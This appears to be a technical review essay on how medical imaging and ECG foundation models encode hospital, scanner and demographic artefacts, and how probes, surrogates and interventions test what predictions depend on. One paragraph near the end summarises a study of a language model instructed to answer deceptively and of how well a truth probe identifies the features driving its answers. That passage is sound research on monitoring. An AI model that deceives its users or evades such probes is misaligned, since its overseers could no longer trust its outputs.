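A model trained to reconstruct images can reduce its error more by encoding an artefact than a sign of disease, if the artefact changes the pixels more. Suppose a grey image has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, and one hospital's scanner makes every pixel 5 units brighter. If the model doesn't encode this shift, the squared error grows by 50,176 × 5², or about 1.25 million. If an abnormal cell nucleus makes 400 pixels 40 units darker, leaving it out adds 400 × 40², or 640,000. Encoding the scanner's effect therefore reduces the error about twice as much as encoding the sign of disease, although a person might not notice the difference in brightness.

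Contrastive training has the same weakness for another reason. The model often learns to recognise that two crops come from the same image. Those crops share a scanner and a stain as well as tissue, so colour alone can help match them. Developers try to prevent this by randomly changing the colours during training, but Grisi and colleagues note that the signatures persist in current models. Training on captioned images rewards whatever helps match an image to its caption, including any writing in the image.

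The artefact does little harm while it is unrelated to disease. But if one hospital contributes mostly cancers and another mostly healthy tissue, a predictor later trained with labels can use the hospital's signature as a shortcut, and it will look accurate until someone tests it elsewhere. The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of tissue images, carries this risk. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its source codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so anything that reveals the code also reveals the diagnosis.

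### The COVID X-ray experiment

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a case of this kind in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's body language. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

They imitated the early months of the pandemic, when researchers had few COVID-19 X-rays and combined them with older collections. They took 2,597 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken between 1992 and 2015, before COVID existed. They added 535 X-rays from a collection on the website GitHub that came from many sources, 342 with COVID and 193 without.

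They used PubMedCLIP, a foundation model trained on radiology images paired with captions, to turn each X-ray into numbers. PubMedCLIP was trained without diagnosis labels, but a caption can easily name a disease. They then trained a classifier to detect COVID from PubMedCLIP's representations of 2,992 of the images. The test set had 70 images with COVID and 70 without, all from other patients.

| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate |
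|---|---|---|
| All 140 | 88.6% | 14% |
| The 95 from GitHub | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier got every NIH image right, so all its false alarms came from the GitHub collection. Its 40% false alarm rate there is based on only 25 COVID-free test images, 10 of which it got wrong. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but even 20% would be poor for a diagnostic test.

The 88.6% means little because a classifier could come within seven points of it while ignoring the lungs. If it called every GitHub image COVID and every NIH image healthy, it would catch all 70 COVID cases and correctly clear 45 of the 70 images without COVID, the ones from NIH. Its balanced accuracy would be (100% + 64%)/2, or 82%. Within the GitHub collection, the same rule would score only 50%, so the real classifier's 75.2% there shows that it had found something beyond the source.

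Splitting the results by source works only if someone recorded the source. Kauffmann and colleagues also used a method called BiLRP, which needs neither the source nor a diagnosis. It starts from the similarity that a model assigns to two images, y = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩, where Φ(x) is the list of numbers for one image and Φ(x′) is the list for the other. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. BiLRP then works backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides y among pairs of places, one in each image. A pair gets a large share if its two places together contributed much to the similarity.

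For the pairs of COVID X-rays that Kauffmann and colleagues display, the similarity came largely from text-like marks on the images, which have nothing to do with the lungs. They conclude that the marks explain the false alarms, since X-rays with and without COVID in the GitHub collection can carry similar writing. This is plausible, but showing what makes two images similar gives only indirect evidence of what a classifier does with them.

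Kauffmann and colleagues tested the idea more directly on photographs. CLIP, the general model behind PubMedCLIP, identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when they pasted a logo onto every picture. After they removed the internal features that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without the logo and 85.0% with it. This repair did not reduce accuracy here, but developers have to know which artefact to look for. Two other label-free models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were almost unaffected by the logo, but they tended to recognise fish by the people holding them. Since all these models were given the same photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data.

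### Counting neighbours

Tissue images offer a cleaner test because researchers can collect images of the same diseases from several hospitals. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue a little differently. Models process the scanned slides in small square patches. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) ran 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five centres through ten foundation models.

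They measured robustness by looking at each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the latent space. The robustness index is:

R = (neighbours from the same type of cancer) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

Both counts are totals over all patches. An index above 1 means cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the centre does. Virchow2 was the only model with an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, and a formula fitted to its representation predicted the centre correctly 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

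The centre also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its neighbours and examined the neighbours that had led to a wrong answer. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the closest of them came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

This first index has a flaw, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer and the centre counts on both sides and pulls the ratio towards 1. PathoROB, a public benchmark published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, uses a stricter version that ignores such neighbours:

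RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, and OS is the number with different biology from the same centre. The result runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that biology and centre have equal influence. Suppose 25 of a patch's 50 neighbours share both its cancer and its centre, 5 share only the cancer, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The old index is 30/40, or 0.75, which looks close to its balance point of 1. The new index is 5/20, or 0.25.

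PathoROB covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped build it, reports that the hospital could be identified from the representations of 20 foundation models with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. In one of BIFOLD's examples, a predictor had associated a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently classified an obviously malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

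Models trained on more varied data did better, as did larger ones and those that also learned from text.

The new index also has problems, which Grisi and colleagues describe. It pools all patches into one score, which can hide a minority of vulnerable patches. It also leaves out any patch whose neighbours all share both its biology and its centre. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images from breast cancer patients, each model's score was based on fewer than half of the patches, and the set of patches differed between models.

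Their alternative gives every patch its own margin. They find the five nearest patches with the same biology from other centres, and the five nearest with different biology from the same centre, and compare the average distances. A positive margin means that the patches with the same biology are closer. On Camelyon, the median margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models and negative for 7. Even for Virchow2, which shared the highest median, the same-centre patches were at least as close in 13% of cases. For Hibou-L, which had the lowest median, this happened in 99% of cases.

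Hibou-L could still tell tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, the same as CONCH, which shared the highest median margin with Virchow2. Someone who checked only whether the two representations contained the disease would have rated them equal. Across the 20 models, the median margin was only loosely related to how well a representation revealed tumour (rank correlation 0.56), but it fell strongly as the representation revealed more about the centre (−0.94). Information about the centre is the medical version of the apparatus factor that worried Campbell and Fiske, and a test for agreement with disease cannot detect it.

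As a control, the same study also tested a model trained on ordinary photographs instead of tissue images. It had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology models, although it was somewhat worse than most of the 20 at recognising tumour, scoring 0.92. Training on tissue images had improved how those 11 models represented biology, but had strengthened the centre's signature at least as much.

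### When does the signature do harm?

A representation can encode the hospital without the prediction depending on it. Suppose one axis, z₁, tracks a tumour and another, z₂, tracks the hospital. A predictor that calculates 2z₁ + 0z₂ ignores the hospital axis, even though someone could still read the hospital from it. Separate tests are needed to find out whether a particular predictor ignores the hospital.

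Studies that compare whole models give mixed answers. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, compared eight models on 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals that used different scanners. Models whose representations clustered more by hospital tended to classify tumours less well. The clustering accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy with a classifier that only compares averages, and 35% with one that learns how much weight to give each part of a slide. Neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would require about 50% with only eight models. PLIP performed worst by far and also clustered most by hospital, but it was trained on images posted on Twitter and may simply be a weaker model.

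By contrast, Ebbert and Della Corte found that a representation can carry both useful biology and a strong signature of the slide. They tested how well seven models graded tissue from nine prostate biopsies from one centre, either on slides that the classifier had already seen parts of or on entirely new ones. Accuracy was 20 to 27 percentage points lower on new slides, so slide-specific signatures were inflating accuracy on the easier test. HistoEncoder graded new slides best (60%), but its representation also revealed most clearly which slide a patch came from (90%, against 11% by chance). It had trained only on prostate tissue, and may have picked up more features of every kind. Nine slides are a very small sample, however.

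Controlled experiments are more encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* varied the staining and scanning of soft-tissue tumours, and reports that UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN held up well, particularly when the classifier's training data included a few slides with varied stains. Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher margins lost less accuracy when a shortcut was available. Together, these results suggest that the hospital signature does much more harm when the labelled data link the hospital to the disease than when they don't.

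For FactorECG, the test in Virginia is mildly reassuring, and it is better evidence than the absence of labels. If the Dutch formula had depended heavily on some quirk of Dutch recordings, it should have ranked patients less accurately in Virginia, but its accuracy barely dropped.

### Fine-tuning away the scanner

By late 2026, developers could fix much of the problem in existing pathology models. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) briefly retrained ten models and raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Average performance on other tasks, such as predicting gene activity, mostly rose too. The team, which works for the company Waiv, has released two of the improved models but does not describe the method in the paper.

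*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents a full training recipe, SPECTRA, with code. It uses tissue slices that researchers had stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners, so the same 16,278 locations appear under 91 conditions. In each training step, the model is given a patch under one condition and must find the same location among 900 patches from another condition. Because all 900 share a stain and a scanner, the model can't use either to pick out the match and has to rely on the tissue.

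| Model | PathoROB index before | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Both methods bring most models to about 0.9, almost regardless of their starting values. For example, before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representation of the Camelyon patches fell into groups that partly matched the medical centres and had no relation to whether a patch contained cancer. Afterwards, the groups matched the presence of cancer and had almost no relation to the centres, even though the fine-tuning data included none of those five centres.

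The repair has limits. The original Phikon reached only 0.63, and only 0.24 on Camelyon. SPECTRA's scores are also somewhat inflated, because its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training. Several of their models also became worse at assigning correct probabilities to their answers. Even at an index of 0.9, one in ten of the neighbours counted shares the patch's hospital but not its disease.

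SPECTRA also uses no diagnosis labels, but it differs from the training that produced the problem in how it chooses pairs. Requiring patches from different scanners to match encourages the model to discard information about the scanner, which it can keep when both patches come from the same one. This choice of pairs assumes that scanner differences are irrelevant, which is a good assumption here.

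### Age, sex and race

Hospitals and scanners are irrelevant to a patient's disease, but demographic attributes are harder to dismiss because age changes the risk of most illnesses. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) tested how well a linear formula could recover each demographic attribute from the representations of three foundation models, using chest X-rays from 15,000 patients in the CheXpert collection. RAD-DINO had been trained on X-rays, BiomedCLIP on biomedical images with text, and DINOv2 on general images.

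| Model | Age (AUC) | Race (AUC) | Sex (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Doctors cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so its presence in all three representations could easily go unnoticed.

Next they trained classifiers to detect disease and compared how often these misclassified sick patients as healthy. With BiomedCLIP, this happened 16.7 percentage points more often for patients under 40 than for those aged 60 to 80. The rate was about 10 points higher for Black patients than for white patients with both BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. It was almost the same for men and women, although sex was the easiest attribute to recover. How strongly a representation encodes an attribute is therefore a poor guide to how much more often disease is missed in one group than another.

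Askari and Golnari tested whether the encoding mattered by erasing it with LEACE, a method that adjusts the representation so that no linear formula fitted to the same data can recover the chosen attributes. The gap for patients under 40 shrank from 16.7 to 5.4 points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO, while AUC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. So the classifiers had been using information about age, or something closely tied to it, in a way that hurt younger patients. A likely reason is that young people in the collection were more often healthy, which made youth look like a sign of health.

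Erasure did less to close the gap between Black and white patients. With BiomedCLIP the gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no change, and with RAD-DINO it barely changed. Among patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap reversed, from 2.7 points in their favour to 3.5 points against them. The erasure was also incomplete, because a small neural network could still recover sex from the adjusted RAD-DINO representation with an AUC of 0.994. The gaps between groups followed a different pattern in a second collection of X-rays, so erasure that works in one hospital may not work in another.

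*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 299 models on chest X-rays from two collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. None of the models had a significant racial difference in AUC in either collection. But the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 259 of the models on MIMIC-CXR and in 140 on CheXpert.

Both findings can be true because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients within each group. As an invented example, suppose that scores in group A average 0 for healthy people and 1.5 for sick people, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that all scores in group B are 0.3 higher. The AUC is 0.86 in both groups. But if doctors treat every score above 1 as positive, 16% of healthy people in group A get a false alarm, compared with 24% in group B, entirely because both groups share one threshold.

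The models in the study had learned their representations in different ways, which made almost no difference to how often a significant racial gap in false positives appeared:

| How the model learned its representation | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|
| From images alone, without labels | 74 of 78 (95%) |
| From images with labels | 73 of 78 (94%) |
| From images with radiology reports | 125 of 130 (96%) |

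Balancing the training images by race did not narrow the gap either. The median gap was 9.6 points with balanced data and 8.9 with the natural mix. Removing demographic terms from the reports left it at 9.2. The first two rows of the table look similar, but they should differ if label-free encoding were free of bias.

### Rotating the scanner out

Erasing an attribute requires a record of it for each patient. In *Disentanglement of Biological and Technical Factors via Latent Space Rotation*, Pan, Seeböck and colleagues (2025) used pairs of lung CT images to separate scanner effects from biology. A CT scanner's software can turn the same raw measurements into a smooth image or a sharp one, depending on a setting called the reconstruction kernel. Hospitals often store both versions, which show the same lung at the same moment and differ only for technical reasons.

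The team trained an ordinary autoencoder to compress small patches of lung into 512 numbers, then froze it and proceeded as follows:

1. They took pairs of patches and subtracted one list of latent numbers from the other. In some pairs the location in the lung was the same and the settings differed. In others the settings were the same and the location differed.
2. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The direction it relied on became the main technical axis.
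3. They removed that direction from the differences and used PCA on the remainder to find further technical axes, then added the average shift between settings. Together these axes form the columns of a matrix P, at right angles to one another and each of length 1.
4. They split every patch's latent numbers z into a technical part, PPᵀz, and a biological part, z − PPᵀz.

With a single technical axis, the split is easy to do by hand. If the axis is (0.8, 0.6) and a patch sits at (2, 1), its position along the axis is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The technical part is 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32), and subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves the biological part, (0.24, −0.32). Moving the patch along the technical axis does not change the biological part.

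Pan and colleagues use the freedom to rotate a latent space, which makes axes arbitrary in other settings. They use the extra information in the pairs to choose a direction.

They sorted lung patches into tissue types and checked whether each patch stayed in the same type when the kernel changed. The adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 19% higher with the biological part than with the full representation. The method also beat four established ways of harmonising scans. In 102 patients with a scarring lung disease, from a separate collection with scanners from four manufacturers, the tissue types were more strongly associated with survival at four of the five levels of detail tried and more weakly at the fifth.

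The evidence that the split isolates the scanner is less complete. A classifier identified the kernel with 91.6% accuracy from the technical part, but with only 61.4% from the full representation. Since the full representation contains everything in the technical part, the classifier must have missed information that was there. A low score for the kernel therefore does not prove that the information is gone. The paper does not report a more telling measure, the accuracy of identifying the kernel from the biological part with a classifier strong enough to find any remaining information.

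The method also depends on pairs that differ only in technology. If researchers instead compared patients from two hospitals, and one hospital treated sicker people, the "technical" axis would partly describe disease, and removing it would also remove some of the biology. For ECGs, researchers could create suitable pairs by processing one raw recording with two manufacturers' software, and the axes that changed between the two versions would reflect the software.

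## Does the prediction depend on the features that match?

Suppose a model predicts who will die within five years, and one of its latent axes follows QRS width. Its developer could claim that the representation contains information about QRS width, that the prediction uses it, or that the explanation shown to a doctor describes this use correctly. The last claim concerns fidelity, the degree to which an explanation describes what the prediction depends on. Correlations, traversals and clusters of patients are evidence only for the first claim, because researchers can produce all of them without running the predictor.

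### What a probe can show

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a patient's sex, from a model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, those numbers usually contain that information. But the probe has its own weights, and the model's predictor may combine the same numbers differently.

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) conclude that training a new final layer to predict a patient characteristic cannot, by itself, establish whether the original predictor used it. They illustrate this with coloured shapes. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape can rely on the same two features, even when knowing an object's colour does not help predict its shape. As a medical example, suppose a predictor scores disease as x₁ + x₂, and being male raises x₁ by 1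 and lowers x₂ by 1. A probe that calculates x₁ − x₂ finds a difference of 2 between the sexes, but the two changes cancel out in the disease score.

Probes can also be wrong about whether a feature is present in the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe may detect something correlated with the property instead of the property itself, and that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. For example, a probe for QRS width could partly be detecting age, since the QRS complex tends to widen as people get older.

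In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether patient attributes are present in a model's representation and whether classifiers use them. They tested how well probes could predict 24 attributes from six foundation models' representations of 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. For each attribute, they then removed the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from that attribute, trained a new classifier on the rest, and measured how much accuracy it lost, on average, in detecting ten findings such as fluid around the lungs.

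| Attribute | How well a probe reads it (AUC) | Loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read but mattered least for the findings. The loss depended more on how strongly an attribute and a finding were associated in these patients, which accounted for about half of the variation in the loss.

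The losses still need careful interpretation. Heart failure can enlarge the heart and fill the lungs with fluid, so removing everything linked to it also removes some of the signs the classifier is supposed to detect. A loss near zero is also ambiguous because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal. It shows that a classifier can perform about as well without the attribute, perhaps by using a substitute. *Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (2026) lists similar possibilities for its own test: the predictor may not use the variable, the representation may encode it only weakly, or other features may make it redundant.

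Linear removal was incomplete, as it was in Askari and Golnari's experiment. A small neural network could still predict sex from what remained (AUC 0.97), so Kim and colleagues repeated the test for five attributes with a method that also removes nonlinear information. The attributes ranked in the same order, with heart failure and age mattering most and sex and race least.

### The cost of readable ECG features

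The December 2025 study led by Imperial College London tests more directly what happens when a prediction must rely on readable features. Patlatzoglou and colleagues used about 1.17 million ECGs from 189,542 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, about a fifth of whom died within five years. They trained predictors of age, sex and death within five years on half of the ECGs and tested them on another 40%, with no patient in both groups.

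They first compared VAEs with capacities of 25, 50, 100 and 200 nats. A small neural network made better predictions from the latent numbers when the VAE had more capacity. Its AUC for death rose from 0.79 at 25 nats to 0.81 at 200 nats, and its average error in age fell from 9.7 to 8.5 years. The main comparison used the 80-axis VAE, which had also been trained on the Brazilian tracings.

| Predictor | Input | Age (average error, years) | Sex (AUC) | Death within five years (AUC) |
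|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | Full ten-second ECG | 7.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Large neural network | Median beat | 7.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Large neural network | Median beat rebuilt by the VAE | 8.33 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Small neural network | 80 latent numbers | 8.38 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear or logistic formula | 80 latent numbers | 10.04 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 80 latent numbers | 10.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

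Given one patient who died within five years and one who survived, the best network rates the survivor as more likely to die 13% of the time, compared with 28% for SCAN, the most explainable model.

### How VAE-SCAN works

A logistic formula can show which axes raised one patient's risk, but it cannot draw a typical high-risk heartbeat. A symbol-concept association network (SCAN) can do both. Computer vision researchers developed SCAN to link words to visual features, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues adapted it to ECGs.

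SCAN is a second VAE that takes a label, such as an age, instead of a heartbeat. Its encoder turns the label into a bell curve on each of the 80 ECG axes, and its decoder turns a position on those axes back into a label. Training keeps the ECG model fixed and maximises

L = E_q(u|y)[log p(y|u)] − β · KL(q(u|y) ‖ p(u)) − λ · KL(q(z|x) ‖ q(u|y))

Here y is the label, u is a position drawn from SCAN's curves for that label, and q(z|x) is the ECG model's set of curves for a heartbeat x from a patient with that label. The first two terms are those of an ordinary VAE. The last term, weighted by λ = 10, penalises SCAN when its curves for a label do not cover the patients who have that label.

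Suppose the ECG model places 80-year-olds at an average of 1.0 on some axis, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between patients and an uncertainty of 0.2 for each heartbeat. If only the last term of SCAN's training objective mattered, SCAN would learn a curve for "age 80" with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. On an axis unrelated to age, the curve would stay close to the prior.

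Once trained, the combined system predicts a label by using the ECG encoder to convert a heartbeat into latent numbers and SCAN's decoder to convert those numbers into a label. It explains a label by using SCAN's encoder to convert the label into latent numbers and the ECG decoder to draw the corresponding heartbeat.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues cite the familiar changes in the drawings as support for the model's validity. With increasing age, the PR interval lengthens, the QRS complex becomes wider and lower, and the heart's electrical axis shifts left. With a higher risk of death, the QRS complex widens, the T wave flattens or turns upside down, and the P wave becomes hard to see. But the drawings show the associations learned by SCAN, the least accurate predictor in the study. The network with an AUC of 0.87 might depend on other features.

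### Where the accuracy goes

For predicting death within five years, SCAN's AUC is 0.15 lower than the best network's. Switching to a median beat lowers AUC by 0.03, and passing that beat through the VAE lowers it by another 0.03. Replacing the large network with a small one that uses the 80 latent numbers causes no measurable drop, so those numbers contain almost all the useful information in the rebuilt beat.

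The remaining 0.09 is lost after compression, because the readable predictors cannot make full use of the information still in the 80 numbers. Patlatzoglou and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, meaning the axes mix several causes of variation. Entanglement matters especially for SCAN, which scored below the logistic formula even though its decoder is more flexible.

The logistic formula may also lose accuracy because it fits a straight line to each axis. Suppose an axis runs from left bundle branch block to right bundle branch block, and both carry a higher risk of death than the normal beat in the middle. A straight line can't give both ends a higher risk than the middle, even if the axis captures nothing else. Researchers could test this explanation with a formula that fits a separate curve to each axis, which would still be easy to read. If it recovered most of the lost accuracy,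 the straight lines would account for more of the loss than entangled axes.

The small neural network avoids this limitation, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues still call it "a 'black box', an uninterpretable model". It passes the 80 numbers through layers of 256 and 128 units, so the effect of one axis can depend on all the others. A wider QRS complex might raise the predicted risk in one patient and barely change it in another, so knowing what each axis represents isn't enough to explain a prediction.

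The loss in performance may also depend on the task. In the Utrecht study, FactorECG predicted death within a year about as well as a conventional network did. But that network also received only median beats, so the comparison didn't measure how much performance is lost by discarding rhythm.

The VAE lowered accuracy but made predictions more stable. The team tested two large networks on both original and rebuilt median beats. The network trained on originals performed about 9% worse on rebuilt beats, and its predictions for the two versions correlated at 0.85. The network trained on rebuilt beats performed almost equally well on both, with a correlation of 0.98.

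The first network must have used details that the VAE removes, even though the original and rebuilt beats look almost identical. Some of those details may be medically useful, such as pacemaker spikes. Others may be faint muscle activity that correlates with age or illness in these patients. The second network uses neither. Its stability is an advantage against small disturbances of this type, but all the tests used ECGs from the Boston hospital, so they do not show that its predictions would remain more accurate elsewhere.

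### Should outcomes shape the features?

Some researchers see the loss of useful detail as a reason to use labels from the start. In *Discriminative Representation Learning for Clinical Prediction*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to reconstruct its input uses capacity on every kind of variation, including variation unrelated to any outcome. It can store more information about a patient's record without storing any more about whether the patient will die. This argument fits the finding by Patlatzoglou and colleagues that the most informative axes were not always the most predictive.

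Zhang and colleagues train directly on outcomes and add a term that rewards

R = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / tr(Σ)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average representations of patients with and without the outcome, and tr(Σ) is the total spread within the two groups. A high R means that the groups are far apart compared with the differences among their members.

They compared this approach with label-free pretraining on hospital records, on tasks such as predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. All the models had about 35 million parameters. The three pretrained models, which were later trained with labels too, reached AUCs of 0.842 to 0.851. An ordinary model trained only with labels reached 0.859, and the version with the added term reached 0.878. In a second hospital system, the version with the added term again did best, with 0.842 compared with 0.819 for the better of the two pretrained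 models tested there.

These results only partly support the argument. Training with labels from the start improved on the best pretrained model by only 0.008, and the added term contributed another 0.019. Developers could add the same term when fine-tuning a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues also limit their claim to cases where good labels are plentiful, but developers often choose label-free training because labels are scarce. Training on outcomes also makes a later match with a known disease feature less surprising, and so weaker evidence.

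### Explaining one network with another

Developers can keep an accurate black box and train a separate, readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. Several ECG teams build their surrogates from a VAE that the black box did not use to make its predictions.

In *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases*, Liang, Sau and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on 988,618 pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasounds from Shanghai to predict which patients would develop a moderately or severely leaking heart valve. For patients in Boston, the networks' C-statistics were 0.70 for the mitral and tricuspid valves and 0.65 for the aortic valve.

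To explain these predictions, the team trained a VAE on median beats and fitted a linear model that predicted each network's output from the VAE's latent variables. They then varied each of the three latent variables with the highest t-values and plotted how the beat changed. A wide QRS complex shaped like left bundle branch block was important for all three valves, and the shape of the P wave was important for the mitral and tricuspid valves.

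These features make medical sense, but a t-value is weak evidence of what a network uses. It divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty, so it grows with the number of patients. For a single axis, t = r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the axis and the network's output and n is the number of patients. With 34,214 patients, the size of the Boston group, a correlation of 0.05 gives a t-value of about 9.3, though the axis explains only 0.25% of the variation in the output. The results section names the features but gives no figure for how closely the paper's formula reproduces the networks' output.

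The surrogate also uses less information than the networks, which received the full ten-second ECG. The VAE received only one median beat, so the surrogate cannot represent a prediction that depends on an irregular rhythm. In the mortality comparison by Patlatzoglou and colleagues, a logistic formula on latent numbers performed much worse than the ten-second network. That formula predicted deaths instead of imitating a network, but a linear surrogate has similar limits.

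Liang and colleagues also separately averaged the heartbeats of the 10,000 ECGs with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. This shows how the two groups differ, but not necessarily why their scores differ. For example, older people are more likely to develop valve disease, so the high-risk average will probably include harmless effects of age. Liang and colleagues describe the predictions as "mediated through detection of subclinical cardiac chamber remodelling", which goes further than this evidence. They base that description on correlations between the scores and the size and function of the heart's chambers.

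The practice is common enough to deserve its own standards. *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension* follows the same procedure and states that it used the VAE only for explanation. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography derived body mass index* also uses a method called SHAP to rank the latent numbers by their influence on the surrogate, which is an XGBoost model that combines many small decision trees. The ranking describes the original network only if the network and the surrogate depend on the same features.

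A basic check on fidelity is R², the share of variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces in new patients. Researchers should also report R² separately for high-risk patients, because a surrogate can match the network well overall but poorly in this group, where the decision matters. Although a low R² would rule out the surrogate's explanation, a high one can occur even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose a network uses only the patient's age, which correlates at 0.9 with a latent axis for QRS width. A surrogate given only that axis would reach an R² of 0.81, even though the network does not use QRS width at all.

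A better check is to change the feature in the ECG and run the original network again. Researchers could use the VAE's decoder to widen the QRS complex in every beat of a recording without changing the rhythm. If the surrogate is faithful, the network's score should change by about as much as the surrogate predicts. It should change less when researchers make an equally large change along an axis that has little effect on the surrogate's prediction. They should compare the edited ECG with an unedited one that has also gone through the VAE, since Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that reconstructing an ECG can by itself affect a network's output.

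An explanation based on a formula's weights avoids the surrogate problem, because the weights determine the prediction. A smaller gap remains between the traversal, which shows how the decoder's output changes along an axis, and the prediction, which uses the number that the encoder produced. The encoder might respond to a faint detail that barely appears in the decoder's output. Some FactorECG axes suggest this, because they look flat in traversals but have genetic associations.

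### Changing a feature and measuring the result

Intervention tests check directly whether a prediction depends on a feature. Researchers change or remove the feature inside the model, leave everything else alone and measure how the prediction changes. Duan and colleagues did this with the sparse features of their ECG foundation model. They trained linear predictors for left bundle branch block, a wide QRS complex, age and death within a year. For each target, they found the feature that contributed most to the score, set it to zero in 80 high-confidence patients and ran the unchanged predictor again.

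Removing the feature lowered the predicted log-odds by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death. A fall of 0.62 would reduce a predicted probability of 90% to about 83%, so the prediction depends partly on this feature but mostly on others. Removing a random feature of similar strength, or one for atrial fibrillation, left the predictions unchanged.

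The design guaranteed part of this result. In a linear predictor, removing a feature changes the score by exactly what that feature contributed, and the team had picked the largest contributor. They had also chosen an atrial fibrillation feature whose direction the predictor ignored. The size of the effect and the comparison with random features are more informative. The team tested a simple predictor that they built on top of the foundation model, so a hospital's own predictor would need a separate test.

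The features that most closely match a concept may not be the ones a model's output depends on most. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model instructed to answer factual statements deceptively, along with an existing probe that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether a statement is true. The study split those numbers into sparse features and ranked them once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

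The team then removed features and counted how often the answer switched between "true" and "false". They ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing features on both lists switched 12% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe's features therefore mattered, but alignment with the probe was a poor way to find the ones that mattered most.

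### Clinical concepts inside language models

The most extensive medical test of this kind also involves language models. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched 11 downloadable models for internal directions that correspond to broad groups of disease. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries. A professional coder had given each one a main diagnosis code from ICD-9, a classification that hospitals used for records and billing. The team grouped these codes into 17 chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease.

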